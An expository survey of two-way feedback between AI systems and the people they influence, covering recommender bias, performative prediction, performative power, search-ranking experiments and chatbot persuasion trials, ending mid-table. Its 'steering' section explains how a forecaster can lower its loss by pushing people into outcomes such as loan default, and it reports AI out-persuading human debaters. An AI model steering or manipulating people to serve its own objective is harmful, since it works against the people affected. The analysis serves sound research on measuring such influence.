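# Two-way feedback between deployed AI systems and the people they influence

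## What a feedback loop between an AI system and its users is

A feedback loop between an AI system and its users is a cycle in which the system affects what people do, and what people do later affects the system. In a common example, a video feed puts a video at the top of the screen, a viewer clicks on it, and engineers use the click as data to train the next version of the feed. The click partly reflects the viewer's taste and partly reflects where the feed put the video. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues at Google pointed out in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) that a user may watch a video simply because it ranked high, and that a model trained on such clicks carries this bias into its next rankings.

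A more recent example comes from YouTube. Viewers tend to rate familiar videos higher, so the system predicts higher ratings for familiar videos and recommends them again. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, describe a correction that YouTube now runs. It divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to their viewers, so that familiarity alone no longer lifts a video up the list. In a live test, they report, the share of watch time going to novel videos rose by 0.83 percentage points and the familiar share fell by 0.63, while total watch time hardly moved. (The confidence intervals printed beside these estimates don't contain them, so the sizes deserve some caution.)

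Viewers' earlier clicks helped shape the feed, and their response to it will help shape the next one. A *one-way measure* is a number for how much the AI changes people that leaves out how people change the AI. Using one to describe the feed's effect on its viewers means treating the feed as fixed and separate from them.

### Outcomes, choices, and words

Feedback loops differ in what passes from people back to the system. Forecasting and scoring systems receive outcomes. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and adds that the loop closes only if someone uses the outcome again, for instance to train the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines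 an outcome feedback loop the same way. The theory of models that change what they predict is called performative prediction.

Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. For example, a bank might refit its model every month on data that its own decisions did not help produce. Pagan and colleagues call this an open-loop system with memory.

Recommender systems select the videos, news or products that a person sees, then receive data on what the person clicks, buys and watches. This feedback can occur without any change in the person's interests, because the time someone spends on a topic also depends on how much of it the system has shown. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes an "echo chamber", a shift in the user's interest through repeated exposure, from a "filter bubble", the system's limited selection of content.

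Whether the loop does harm can depend on whether recommendations change users' interests or only the system's record of them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users and a recommender that refitted itself after every round. When they assumed that recommended content pulls a user's interest towards it, interests drifted to the two extremes. When they assumed that recommendations change only the system's record of the user, the loop did some good, because new clicks gradually corrected the system's initial underestimate of one group's interest. The simulation shows what follows from each assumption, but not which one better describes real users.

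Chatbots receive words and ratings from their users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reproduces the feedback forms in Claude, Google's AI Overview and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, among others. It is less clear how much of this material is used in training. According to the paper, the lack of standards for collecting it limits what companies can do with it.

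If a company trains a model on its users' feedback, those users can change how the model answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and an identical copy on feedback from the reverse. On 160 survey questions that were not used in training, the two copies of Mistral-7B chose different answers 12% of the time, and the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B did so 41% of the time. The feedback was synthetic, generated from survey data, and the 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, so these figures don't estimate what happens in the market. They also cover only the effect of people on models. For the effect of models on people, the team relied on an earlier experiment in which political identity predicted which chatbot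 people picked. The loop can therefore operate without anyone changing their political views, as long as people change which model they use and so which model they train.

### Within a conversation and through retraining

A chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has typed so far, so the user and the chatbot can influence each other within minutes, without any change to the model's parameters. Feedback through retraining, in which a model is fitted again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use, is slower but affects more people. Retraining combines one user's words with everyone else's, and the new model then responds to people who had no part in the original exchange.

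Törnberg and colleagues have evidence on both retraining and adaptation to the current user. The diverging copies show the effect of retraining. In a smaller exploratory experiment on adaptation, they trained single models on a balanced mix of preferences, each labelled with the user's party, then told the models the current user's party. Mistral-7B changed its answer with the label on roughly 19–24% of questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3–4%. A model that adapts this way can lean in opposite directions for different users, so an average over all users might show no lean.

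Recommender systems have the same two channels. A click updates the record of that viewer's habits, which the current model uses to choose its next suggestion. The same click may later help train a new model for everyone.

### A model with two equations

A small model makes it possible to say exactly what a one-way measure leaves out. Let *h* be a person's leaning, say towards some topic, and *m* the system's leaning, the extent to which it favours that topic:

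h = h0 + a·m

m = b·h + u

Here h0 is the leaning the person would have without the system, *a* is how far the person moves for each unit of the system's leaning, and *b* is how strongly the system follows the person. *u* is a push by the developer, such as a decision to promote the topic. The person and the system each respond to the other's last value. A round can be one exchange in a conversation or one cycle of retraining.

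Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, and once everything has settled, the developer adds a constant push of one unit. The system's leaning rises by 1, and the person moves by 0.5. The system then responds to the person's move as well as to the push, so its total rise becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.4, and the person's total move becomes 0.7. After another round, the totals are 1.56 for the system and 0.78 for the person. The person's successive steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, each 0.4 times the one before, so their sum approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

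The figures 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and 0.83 are all correct measures of how far the push moved the person, but they include different amounts of feedback. The *open-loop effect*, 0.5, is the effect of a change in the system before people's response has fed back into it. An experiment that ends before the system has responded to its subjects measures this effect. An experiment that runs through one update of the system gives 0.7, and one that runs through two gives 0.78. The *closed-loop effect*, 0.83, is the total effect of the same change once feedback has run its course. A developer who plans to leave the change in place should use the closed-loop effect, and would underestimate it by 40% by relying on the shortest experiment. The open-loop effect is the right measure for a psychologist who wants to know how readily this person responds to a given feed.

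The factor of 0.4 is the *loop gain*, *a* × *b*, the amount by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. It cannot be determined from the open-loop effect alone. If *b* rises to 1.9, the person's first move is still 0.5, but the gain is 0.95 and the final effect is 10. At *b* = 2 the gain reaches 1, every round adds another 0.5, and the person's leaning never settles. If the system leans against its users, with *b* = −0.8, the final effect shrinks to 0.36. A short experiment may therefore understate or overstate the lasting effect.

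Positive feedback amplifies changes, but a linear loop with positive feedback can still settle if its gain is below 1, as this one does. Pagan and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that positive feedback always makes a linear system unstable. They note, more accurately, that saturation can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without limit. People presumably do saturate, since nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day, and the model's linear relationships can hold only over a limited range.

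### Why watching is not enough

If an observer sees the person and the system only when neither is changing, and finds the person at 1.67 and the system at 1.33, three different situations fit these readings.

| Who responds to whom | h0 | a | b | u | Person at rest | System at rest | Final effect of one more unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
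| Only the system responds | 1.67 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Only the person responds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 |

The two readings at rest are not enough to determine *a* or *b*, because the model has four unknowns. If the person and the system respond to each other, the person has moved from 1 to 1.67 without any push from a developer, because the loop has amplified a leaning the person already had. If only the system responds, the person was at 1.67 all along and the system followed.

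Data on many users do not remove the problem. Suppose that h0 and the pushes vary across users, independently and by equal amounts. If the true *a* is 0.5, a regression of *h* on *m* across these users gives a slope of about 0.79, because part of the correlation comes from the system following the users. Economists call this an identification problem.

Social scientists met the same difficulty long before recommender systems existed. In *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, the political scientist James March (1955) tried to define influence between politicians. One of his cases was a President whose announcement affects a Congressman. In a footnote, March set aside "for the moment, at least" the possibility that the Congressman had induced the announcement. Another note borrows the terms "closed loop" and "open loop" from the engineering of automatic control devices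 and illustrates them with voters. Their voting intentions decide which party's account of the economy they hear, that account colours their view of the economy, and that view affects how they intend to vote. March also excluded from his analysis any system whose variables are all determined from within. In terms of the two equations, this is roughly a loop with no outside push to vary.

Two years later, in *The Concept of Power*, Robert Dahl proposed what became a classic one-way measure of power: the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. If a President's television appeal raises the chance of a tax increase in the Senate from 0.1 to 0.4, his power in that matter is 0.3. Dahl also saw that influence can run in the opposite direction from how it appears. He imagined a corporation whose president gets immediate compliance with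 every policy he announces, until an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy to him first. A record of when each person took a position would expose the arrangement, so Dahl required that A's act come before B's response.

Such records are often missing. When Dahl, March and a co-author ranked United States senators by influence, they had to treat each senator's final vote as a sign of his earlier position. A senator who waited to see how a vote would go, and then joined the winning side, would appear in these data to have won over the Senate every time. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A chatbot that has learned to agree with its users poses the same problem, and its case corresponds to the row of the table in which only the system responds.

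Researchers on AI influence have dealt with the loop in three ways, though few have argued with one another by name and their positions show more in how they measure than in what they declare. Some change the system on purpose and count the resulting change in people as its influence, which removes whatever prompted the system's earlier behaviour from the comparison. In the model they would report 0.5, or 0.83 if they could wait long enough. Others measure each direction separately and would report two numbers, corresponding to *a* and *b*. Still others think that only the loop as a whole can be measured, and would report its gain and where it settles. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes human-AI coevolution as a new field of study, belongs with this last group.

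## Performative prediction: models that change what they predict

By the mid-twentieth century, economists had worked out the mathematics of one such loop, between a published forecast and the people who read it. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that a published forecast can still come true if the forecaster picks the number that people's reaction to it will produce.

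A forecast ŷ of a candidate's share of the vote, a number between 0 and 1, can change the result, since some voters may join the expected winner and others may rally to the expected loser. We can write the result as R(ŷ), where R is the response function, and the forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at a forecast of 0, since nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it cannot be positive at a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, meaning the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the gap must be zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For a single number, this is the intermediate value theorem, a special case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate it in *Performative Prediction* with a pencil line that must touch the diagonal of a square to get from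 the left side to the right.

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast of a traffic jam below 50%, and the road then jams nine days in ten. At 50% or above they all stay away, and it jams one day in ten. Whatever number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. (Votes come in whole numbers, so no election responds quite continuously either, but this matters little in a large electorate. If the response stays within half a vote of a continuous curve, some forecast will be within half a vote of the result.)

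Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even when a correct forecast is known to exist, the forecaster would need to know R to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct forecast is also not guaranteed to exist in every economic model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

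A forecaster who doesn't know R can still publish a number, observe the outcome, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. Companies that retrain their models do much the same.

### From one forecast to a deployed model

Juan Perdomo and co-authors brought the problem into machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. A model predicts an outcome for each person from features such as income, and people may change their features as well as the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of bank customers who change their payment patterns because they know a model will score them. The framework represents all such reactions with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that arise once someone deploys a model with parameters θ.

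Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use, and looks for the model with the smallest average error, or loss, on those data. In performative prediction, the relevant loss is the one a model incurs on the data that its own deployment produces. This is its *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

The *performative optimum* is the model with the smallest performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so a company that deploys it and retrains on the new data gets the same model back. The two can differ because a stable model only has to fit its own data better than other models do, and those models would have produced different data if deployed. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, this also makes the optimum harder to recognise. Data from one deployment are enough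 to check stability, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable model if people's reaction is mild enough. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two sets of data is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one has to shift the data points to turn one set into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit. Retraining converges if

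ε < γ/β

In the proof, two deployed models that differ by a distance *d* produce data that differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this difference can move the best fit by at most βε*d*/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. Perdomo and co-authors showed that retraining may fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is dropped.

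### A forecast that raises its own target

Suppose an event happens 30% of the time when nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point of published forecast adds half a point to that rate. The event could be a loan default, as in the earlier example of the bank. With a forecast of θ, the true rate is

0.3 + 0.5θ

A forecaster who starts from the undisturbed rate publishes 0.3, and the rate rises to 0.45. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 0.45, which raises the rate to 0.525. The next forecasts are 0.525 and 0.5625, and they converge to 0.6 because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The distance to 0.6 halves in every round, in line with the theorem. Under squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on sensitivity is 1, and the sensitivity here is 0.5.

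At 0.6 the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, meaning that the event happens as often as predicted, yet the forecasts have doubled the event's rate. As in the two-equation model, measurements taken after the loop has settled cannot reveal this effect, because an event with a fixed rate of 60% would produce the same record. A model's accuracy at that point is therefore no evidence that the model does not influence people.

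*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes medical models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies as a result, the prediction counts as correct. The paper also describes models that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well, and the prediction then counts as an error. The first model would look better than the second if judged by accuracy alone.

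*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that in a loop of this linear form, three successive models are enough to recover the strength of the feedback. The forecasts 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 rise by 0.15 and then by 0.075. The second step is half the first, so the rate changes by 0.5 for each unit change in the forecast. The forecaster can then calculate the undisturbed rate, 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the resting point, 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, without waiting for the loop to settle.

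The method works only if everything else stays constant. If the forecast had no effect and the event were becoming more common, from 0.3 to 0.45 to 0.525, a forecaster who published each latest rate would produce the same three numbers. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the world changes.

### Learning and steering

The calibrated forecast does not have the lowest loss. Squared loss is (1 − θ)² when the event happens and θ² when it doesn't, which gives these averages:

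| Published forecast | Rate that follows | Rate minus forecast | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The performative risk is 0.3 − 0.1θ, so it is lowest at a forecast of 1. That forecast exaggerates, because the event then happens only 80% of the time. But an event with a rate of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a rate of 0.6, and in this example that gain outweighs the error added by exaggerating.

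Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits a model to the data as they are, from *steering*, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. Both occur when the forecaster moves from 0.6 to 1. While the rate is still 0.6, announcing 1 raises the loss from 0.24 to 0.40, so the move fails as learning. Once people react and the rate rises to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.20, so steering lowers the loss by more than the worse fit raised it.

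Retraining alone would never get there, because each round fits the latest data as if they would not change. The forecaster has to know how people respond, or experiment to find out. Retraining can still influence people without any attempt to steer them, and in this example it moved the rate from 0.3 to 0.6.

Steering can reduce a forecaster's loss whether it helps or harms the people concerned. If the undisturbed rate were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the stable forecast would be 0.4, and the forecaster would minimise the loss by announcing 0, which lowers the rate to 0.2. If the forecasts were about loan defaults, the forecaster in the 0.3 case would push borrowers into default and the one in the 0.2 case would keep them out of it, each to reduce its squared error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with a firm's *performative power*, the largest average change in people's data that it could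 cause by changing its algorithm.

### When people react strongly

Retraining can fail to reach a correct forecast even when one exists. Suppose a road jams with probability 1 − θ when the published forecast is θ, because drivers avoid it in proportion to the warning. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But a forecaster who starts at 0.3 sees a rate of 0.7, publishes 0.7, sees a rate of 0.3, and alternates between the two forever. The sensitivity is 1, the limit at which the guarantee no longer holds. Hardt's method of estimating the feedback from successive models would still work. The two steps are 0.4 and −0.4, so their ratio is −1 and the resting point is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

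Feedback in the other direction can make predictions grow without limit. Imagine that a video would get 10 minutes of watch time on its merits, and that each minute of predicted watch time leads the platform to display the video more prominently, which adds 1.5 minutes of actual watch time. If the first prediction is 0, retraining raises it to 10, then 25, then 47.5, and so on. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, can stop this growth. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, the predictions settle at 20 minutes, half the 40 minutes that viewers actually watch. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos by merit.

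Hardt draws the hopeful conclusion from such results that if a click is 90% due to the platform's ranking and 10% due to the item's quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. In the linear model this is right, but convergence is slow. With feedback of 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to cut the error to a tenth of its starting size.

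The conclusion also depends on the feedback being the same for all items, which seems doubtful for real videos. Hardt's formula for unequal feedback divides each item's merit by one minus the strength of its feedback. Suppose one video has a merit of 12 minutes and feedback of 0.5, while another has a merit of 10 minutes but feedback of 0.8, perhaps because its picture attracts clicks wherever viewers notice it. The predictions settle at 24 minutes for the first and 50 for the second. Both are calibrated, but they rank the less deserving video higher.

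### People as a fixed response

In the basic framework, people only respond to the current model. Deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment without memory, which reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The framework therefore leaves out people getting used to a system, losing trust in it or learning how it works.

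Suppose the forecast example is changed so that people have some memory, and the new rate is halfway between the previous rate and 0.3 + 0.5θ, the rate that the forecast would have produced in the original example. The forecasts still settle at 0.6, but they now start 0.3, 0.375, 0.431. Each step is 0.75 times the one before, and an analyst who assumed that people had no memory would take 0.75 as the strength of their response. But a lasting one-point rise in the forecast raises the rate by a quarter of a point at once and by half a point eventually. The estimate is therefore too high for both the immediate and the long-run response, although the resting point it implies is correct.

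Researchers have since added memory to the framework through *stateful* versions, in which the next data depend on the current data as well as on the model. Memory alone doesn't capture learning, because people may also change the rule by which they respond. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after every forecast error. Some, whom he calls hermits, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others, whom he calls trackers, do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run.

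He finds that if a significant share of people are hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how much people believe the forecast. This removes the most demanding requirement of the 1954 results. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even where a correct private one was impossible, because the belief brings about the outcome. These results concern a stylised population choosing between two actions, but they show that how people form their expectations can decide which forecasts come true. The basic framework includes all of this in D(θ), which is fixed in advance. Only the company adapts over the rounds, so the framework cannot address what happens when people adapt too, or whether it matters who adapts faster.

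### Outside change and reacting samples

Real data also change for reasons unconnected with any model, such as seasons, new laws or a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add such changes by treating the data in each round as a mixture. With *w* for the share that comes from outside the loop, their formula is

data in round t = (1 − w) · D(θ) + w · P

where P is a distribution that the model does not affect. Both *w* and P may differ from round to round.

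In the forecast example, suppose half the population never sees the forecast and has its own rate, initially 0.3. The forecast for the whole population then settles at 0.4. If the unexposed half's rate rises to 0.6, the forecast settles at 0.6 instead. That change alone would have raised the overall rate by 0.15, half of the 0.3 increase, and the feedback loop adds another 0.05. Someone who compared the forecasts before and after and attributed the whole 0.2 rise to the model would overstate its influence fourfold.

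The stable model now changes from round to round, so Lee and Zrnic ask how well retraining keeps up with it. They add up the difference in loss between each round's deployed model and the model that would have been stable in that round. For plain retraining, this total stays below a constant plus a multiple of the distance the stable point has travelled. Outside data dilute the feedback, so if at least half the data always come from outside, the convergence condition allows twice the sensitivity. But outside data also make the stable point harder to track when P changes rapidly, because it moves before retraining can reach it. The extension still assumes that the people inside the loop respond by a fixed rule, so it doesn't model people who learn.

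*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company trains on a sample of the population, as companies usually do, and the people in the sample may react to the model too. Most earlier work assumes that the company sees the whole population. In one of the paper's examples, a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test drivers change their routes because of the predictions, the company retrains on the changed routes, and then a larger population reacts in its own way. The paper's version of the framework is stateful, so the effects of earlier models carry over.

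The worst case, they find, is one in which the predictions come true in the sample but fail in the population. In the forecast example, a pilot group might respond as before, with a rate of 0.3 + 0.5θ, and retraining would settle on a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.6. If the wider population reacted equally strongly in the opposite direction, with a rate of 0.3 − 0.5θ, the event would never happen there after a forecast of 0.6. The pilot data would not have revealed this, however large the pilot.

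Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large such errors can become. For the navigation company, the limit depends on the number of test drivers and the share who changed their route because of a prediction. The company can observe that share and uses it to estimate how many drivers will react in the whole region. The more people react, the looser the limit, which the paper describes as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Less intuitively, retraining on a sample that has already reacted can sometimes tighten the limit.

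An example using German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017 illustrates the trade-off. An employment agency predicts who is at risk of long-term unemployment and offers those people job training so that the prediction does not come true. As the agency assigns more people to training, the upper limit on the gap between the model's error in the sample and its error in the population grows. This limit is a worst case, so the actual gap may be much smaller, but an agency that wanted the tightest guarantee would have to train fewer of the people it is meant to help.

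## First view: influence is the effect of a deliberate change to the system

A deliberate change to an AI system is useful for measuring influence because its origin is known. In the two-equation model, a regression across users estimated the effect of the system's leaning at about 0.79 instead of the true 0.5, because the system's leaning partly followed the users'. Suppose the developer overrides the system and gives each user a random leaning *m*. During the override, m = b·h + u no longer holds, so *m* is independent of what the users wanted beforehand, and the same regression gives 0.5.

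The strongest argument for one-way measures builds on this. If chance decides which people get a changed system, any later difference between them and everyone else, beyond what luck would produce, is an effect of the change. This holds even if the people react and the system reacts to their reaction, and researchers don't need to know how either reacts. Trials of blood-pressure drugs work the same way. The body regulates its own blood pressure and may partly counteract a drug, but the difference between patients who took the drug and those who took a placebo is still the drug's effect. Random assignment also deals with Dahl's chameleon, because a chatbot that only echoes its users would not shift them towards a randomly chosen position.

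### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this idea into a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its algorithm. They wanted regulators to be able to assess a platform's power without first having to define its market, which is hard when one service deals with viewers, video makers and advertisers at once. Their definition is

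P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here *u* is a person in the population U, and z(u) is that person's current data, such as hours spent on a video site. An action *f* is something the firm could do, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm, and z_f(u) is the data that person would produce if the firm did it. The function dist gives the distance between z(u) and z_f(u), E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all actions in the set F.

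The quantities z(u) and z_f(u) are *potential outcomes*, the outcomes that one person would have under different actions. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time. An experimenter can still estimate the average difference by letting chance decide who gets which action. (The distribution map of the previous section describes such outcomes for a whole population.)

In the earlier forecast example, where the rate is 0.3 + 0.5θ, moving from the stable forecast of 0.6 to 1 would raise the rate by 0.2, and moving to 0 would lower it by 0.3. If z(u) records whether the event happens to person *u*, and nobody reacts against the general trend, the forecaster's performative power is 0.3, the larger of the two effects. An experimenter who tried only the forecast of 1 would find an effect of 0.2. One experiment therefore gives a lower bound on power, because the firm might have had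 a more effective action available. The forecaster has no reason to announce 0, which would increase the squared loss, but that forecast still counts because performative power measures what a firm could do to people, whether or not it would want to.

Experiments can also understate power, because power measures how far people's behavior shifts regardless of direction. If a new ranking makes half the viewers watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average distance is one hour, but a trial comparing the average viewing time of two groups would show no difference.

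The investigator has to choose the people, the data and the distance, and these choices determine whose power over whom the number measures. For a video platform, U could be the viewers and z(u) the time each spends on radical content. U could also be the video makers, with z(u) describing the length and style of their videos, since they may adapt their work to the ranking algorithm. The distance might then reflect how hard it is for them to change a video, or how much the change matters to viewers. None of these versions measures harm, and Hardt and colleagues say that inferring harm from power requires further argument.

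They also prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. Compared with ordinary training on past data, steering can lower the firm's loss by at most 4·L·P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the forecast example L is 1, so the limit is 1.2, while the forecaster gains only 0.04 by moving from 0.6 to 1. The limit is informative mainly when power is close to zero, which can happen under competition. In a stylised market where two firms offer the same service and people pick the better deal, each firm's power is zero at equilibrium. A regulator who overlooked one of the two firms would still measure low power for the other.

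### Reading power off screen position

Outside researchers usually cannot change a platform's algorithm. Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed the *discrete display design*, a way to derive a lower bound on performative power from the effect of an item's position on the screen.

Suppose a platform scores items for each viewer and displays the two highest-scoring ones in two slots. Small changes to the scores could swap the two items for every viewer. The platform could make those changes, so its power is at least as large as the effect of the swap. That effect is at least as large as the change in viewers' consumption of the item that used to be on top. Researchers who know how many clicks an item loses by dropping one slot therefore have a lower bound on the platform's power.

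For search advertising, Hardt and colleagues used a figure from a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared ads that narrowly won the top slot with ads that narrowly missed it. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's rate of 0.023. The search engine's performative power over ad clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

The design extends its results from single viewers to the whole population by assuming that what a viewer consumes depends only on what the platform shows that viewer. This is plausible for one visit to one page. Over months, however, a platform that retrains on clicks will use some viewers' clicks to choose what others see, so the lasting effect of a swap made for everyone may differ from the effect measured one viewer at a time.

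### An experiment on online search

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found a way to experiment on search engines without their cooperation. The background was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. One question in the case was how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page.

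The researchers wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that hid each page of results as it loaded, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the page, all within about 40 milliseconds. It chose between the unaltered page and six altered arrangements, which swapped two of the top three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour. They also discarded pages that the extension could not reliably identify. This left 45,625 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

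In its usual place, the top result received 43% of clicks. When it traded places with the second result, it received 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. When it dropped to third place, it lost more than half of them. The largest loss, 66% compared with a page in the original order without ads or shopping boxes, came when a demotion was combined with both, as in the conduct the Commission had investigated. Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from searches that triggered a shopping box, so the 66% figure rests on much less data than the others.

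Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how a regulator could use these numbers. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its visits from Google, 70% of those visits come while it ranks among the top two results, and a rearrangement reduces that 70% by an average of four-fifths of the 66%. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

The experiment also suggests how a feedback loop could form. On average, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so if a search engine learned naively from clicks, the data would seem to confirm nearly any order it used. This is close to performative stability. Google's original order still had some merit, because its top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

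The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so the percentages may not hold for everyone, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a demotion by two places. More importantly for the question of feedback, Powermeter changed only what the volunteers saw and left Google's algorithm alone, so the measured losses are open-loop effects. If Google made such a swap for all its users and its ranking responded to clicks, the demoted page might lose clicks, then rank, then more clicks.

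The researchers also kept the changes small so that people would not notice worse results and start searching differently. An experiment on Bing that formed part of the Commission's case had ended after a week because of this problem. The design therefore excludes much of people's adaptation as well as the system's.

### Persuasion trials

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's one-way influence with a persuasion trial. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with skilled humans so far, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a randomly assigned AI or human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something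 non-political. The persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the persuader's group and the control group.

Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the control chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. To find out where the AI's lead came from, the researchers intervened by limiting it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

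In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

The people in these conversations also influenced the AI, but the trial doesn't have to separate the two directions of influence. It randomly assigned people to whole conversations, so the measured effect includes whatever the AI gained by adapting to each person. In this respect, a persuasion trial measures a closed feedback loop, which here lasted a median of 14 minutes. It doesn't measure the slower loop through retraining.

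A trial of one conversation also measures a push that soon ends, whereas the push in the two-equation model is permanent. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Someone who consults a chatbot every day receives the push repeatedly, and the trial cannot measure how these pushes accumulate. The researchers suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

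How the change is defined matters as much here as it does for performative power. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one team found AI messages tailored to a person's psychology to be significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while another found only small effects. It attributes some of the disagreement to different definitions of personalisation.

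### Why a small trial misses the feedback

A trial can capture feedback if the system responds to the trial's participants. A recommender that keeps a record of each user's habits responds to them even when there are only a few. Feedback through retraining on everyone's data is harder to capture, because a small group barely affects the average.

Suppose the system in the two-equation model follows the average leaning of all its users, and the developer gives the one-unit push to only some of them. Once everything has settled, people have moved by these amounts:

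| Share of users who get the push | Users with the push | Users without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.503 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
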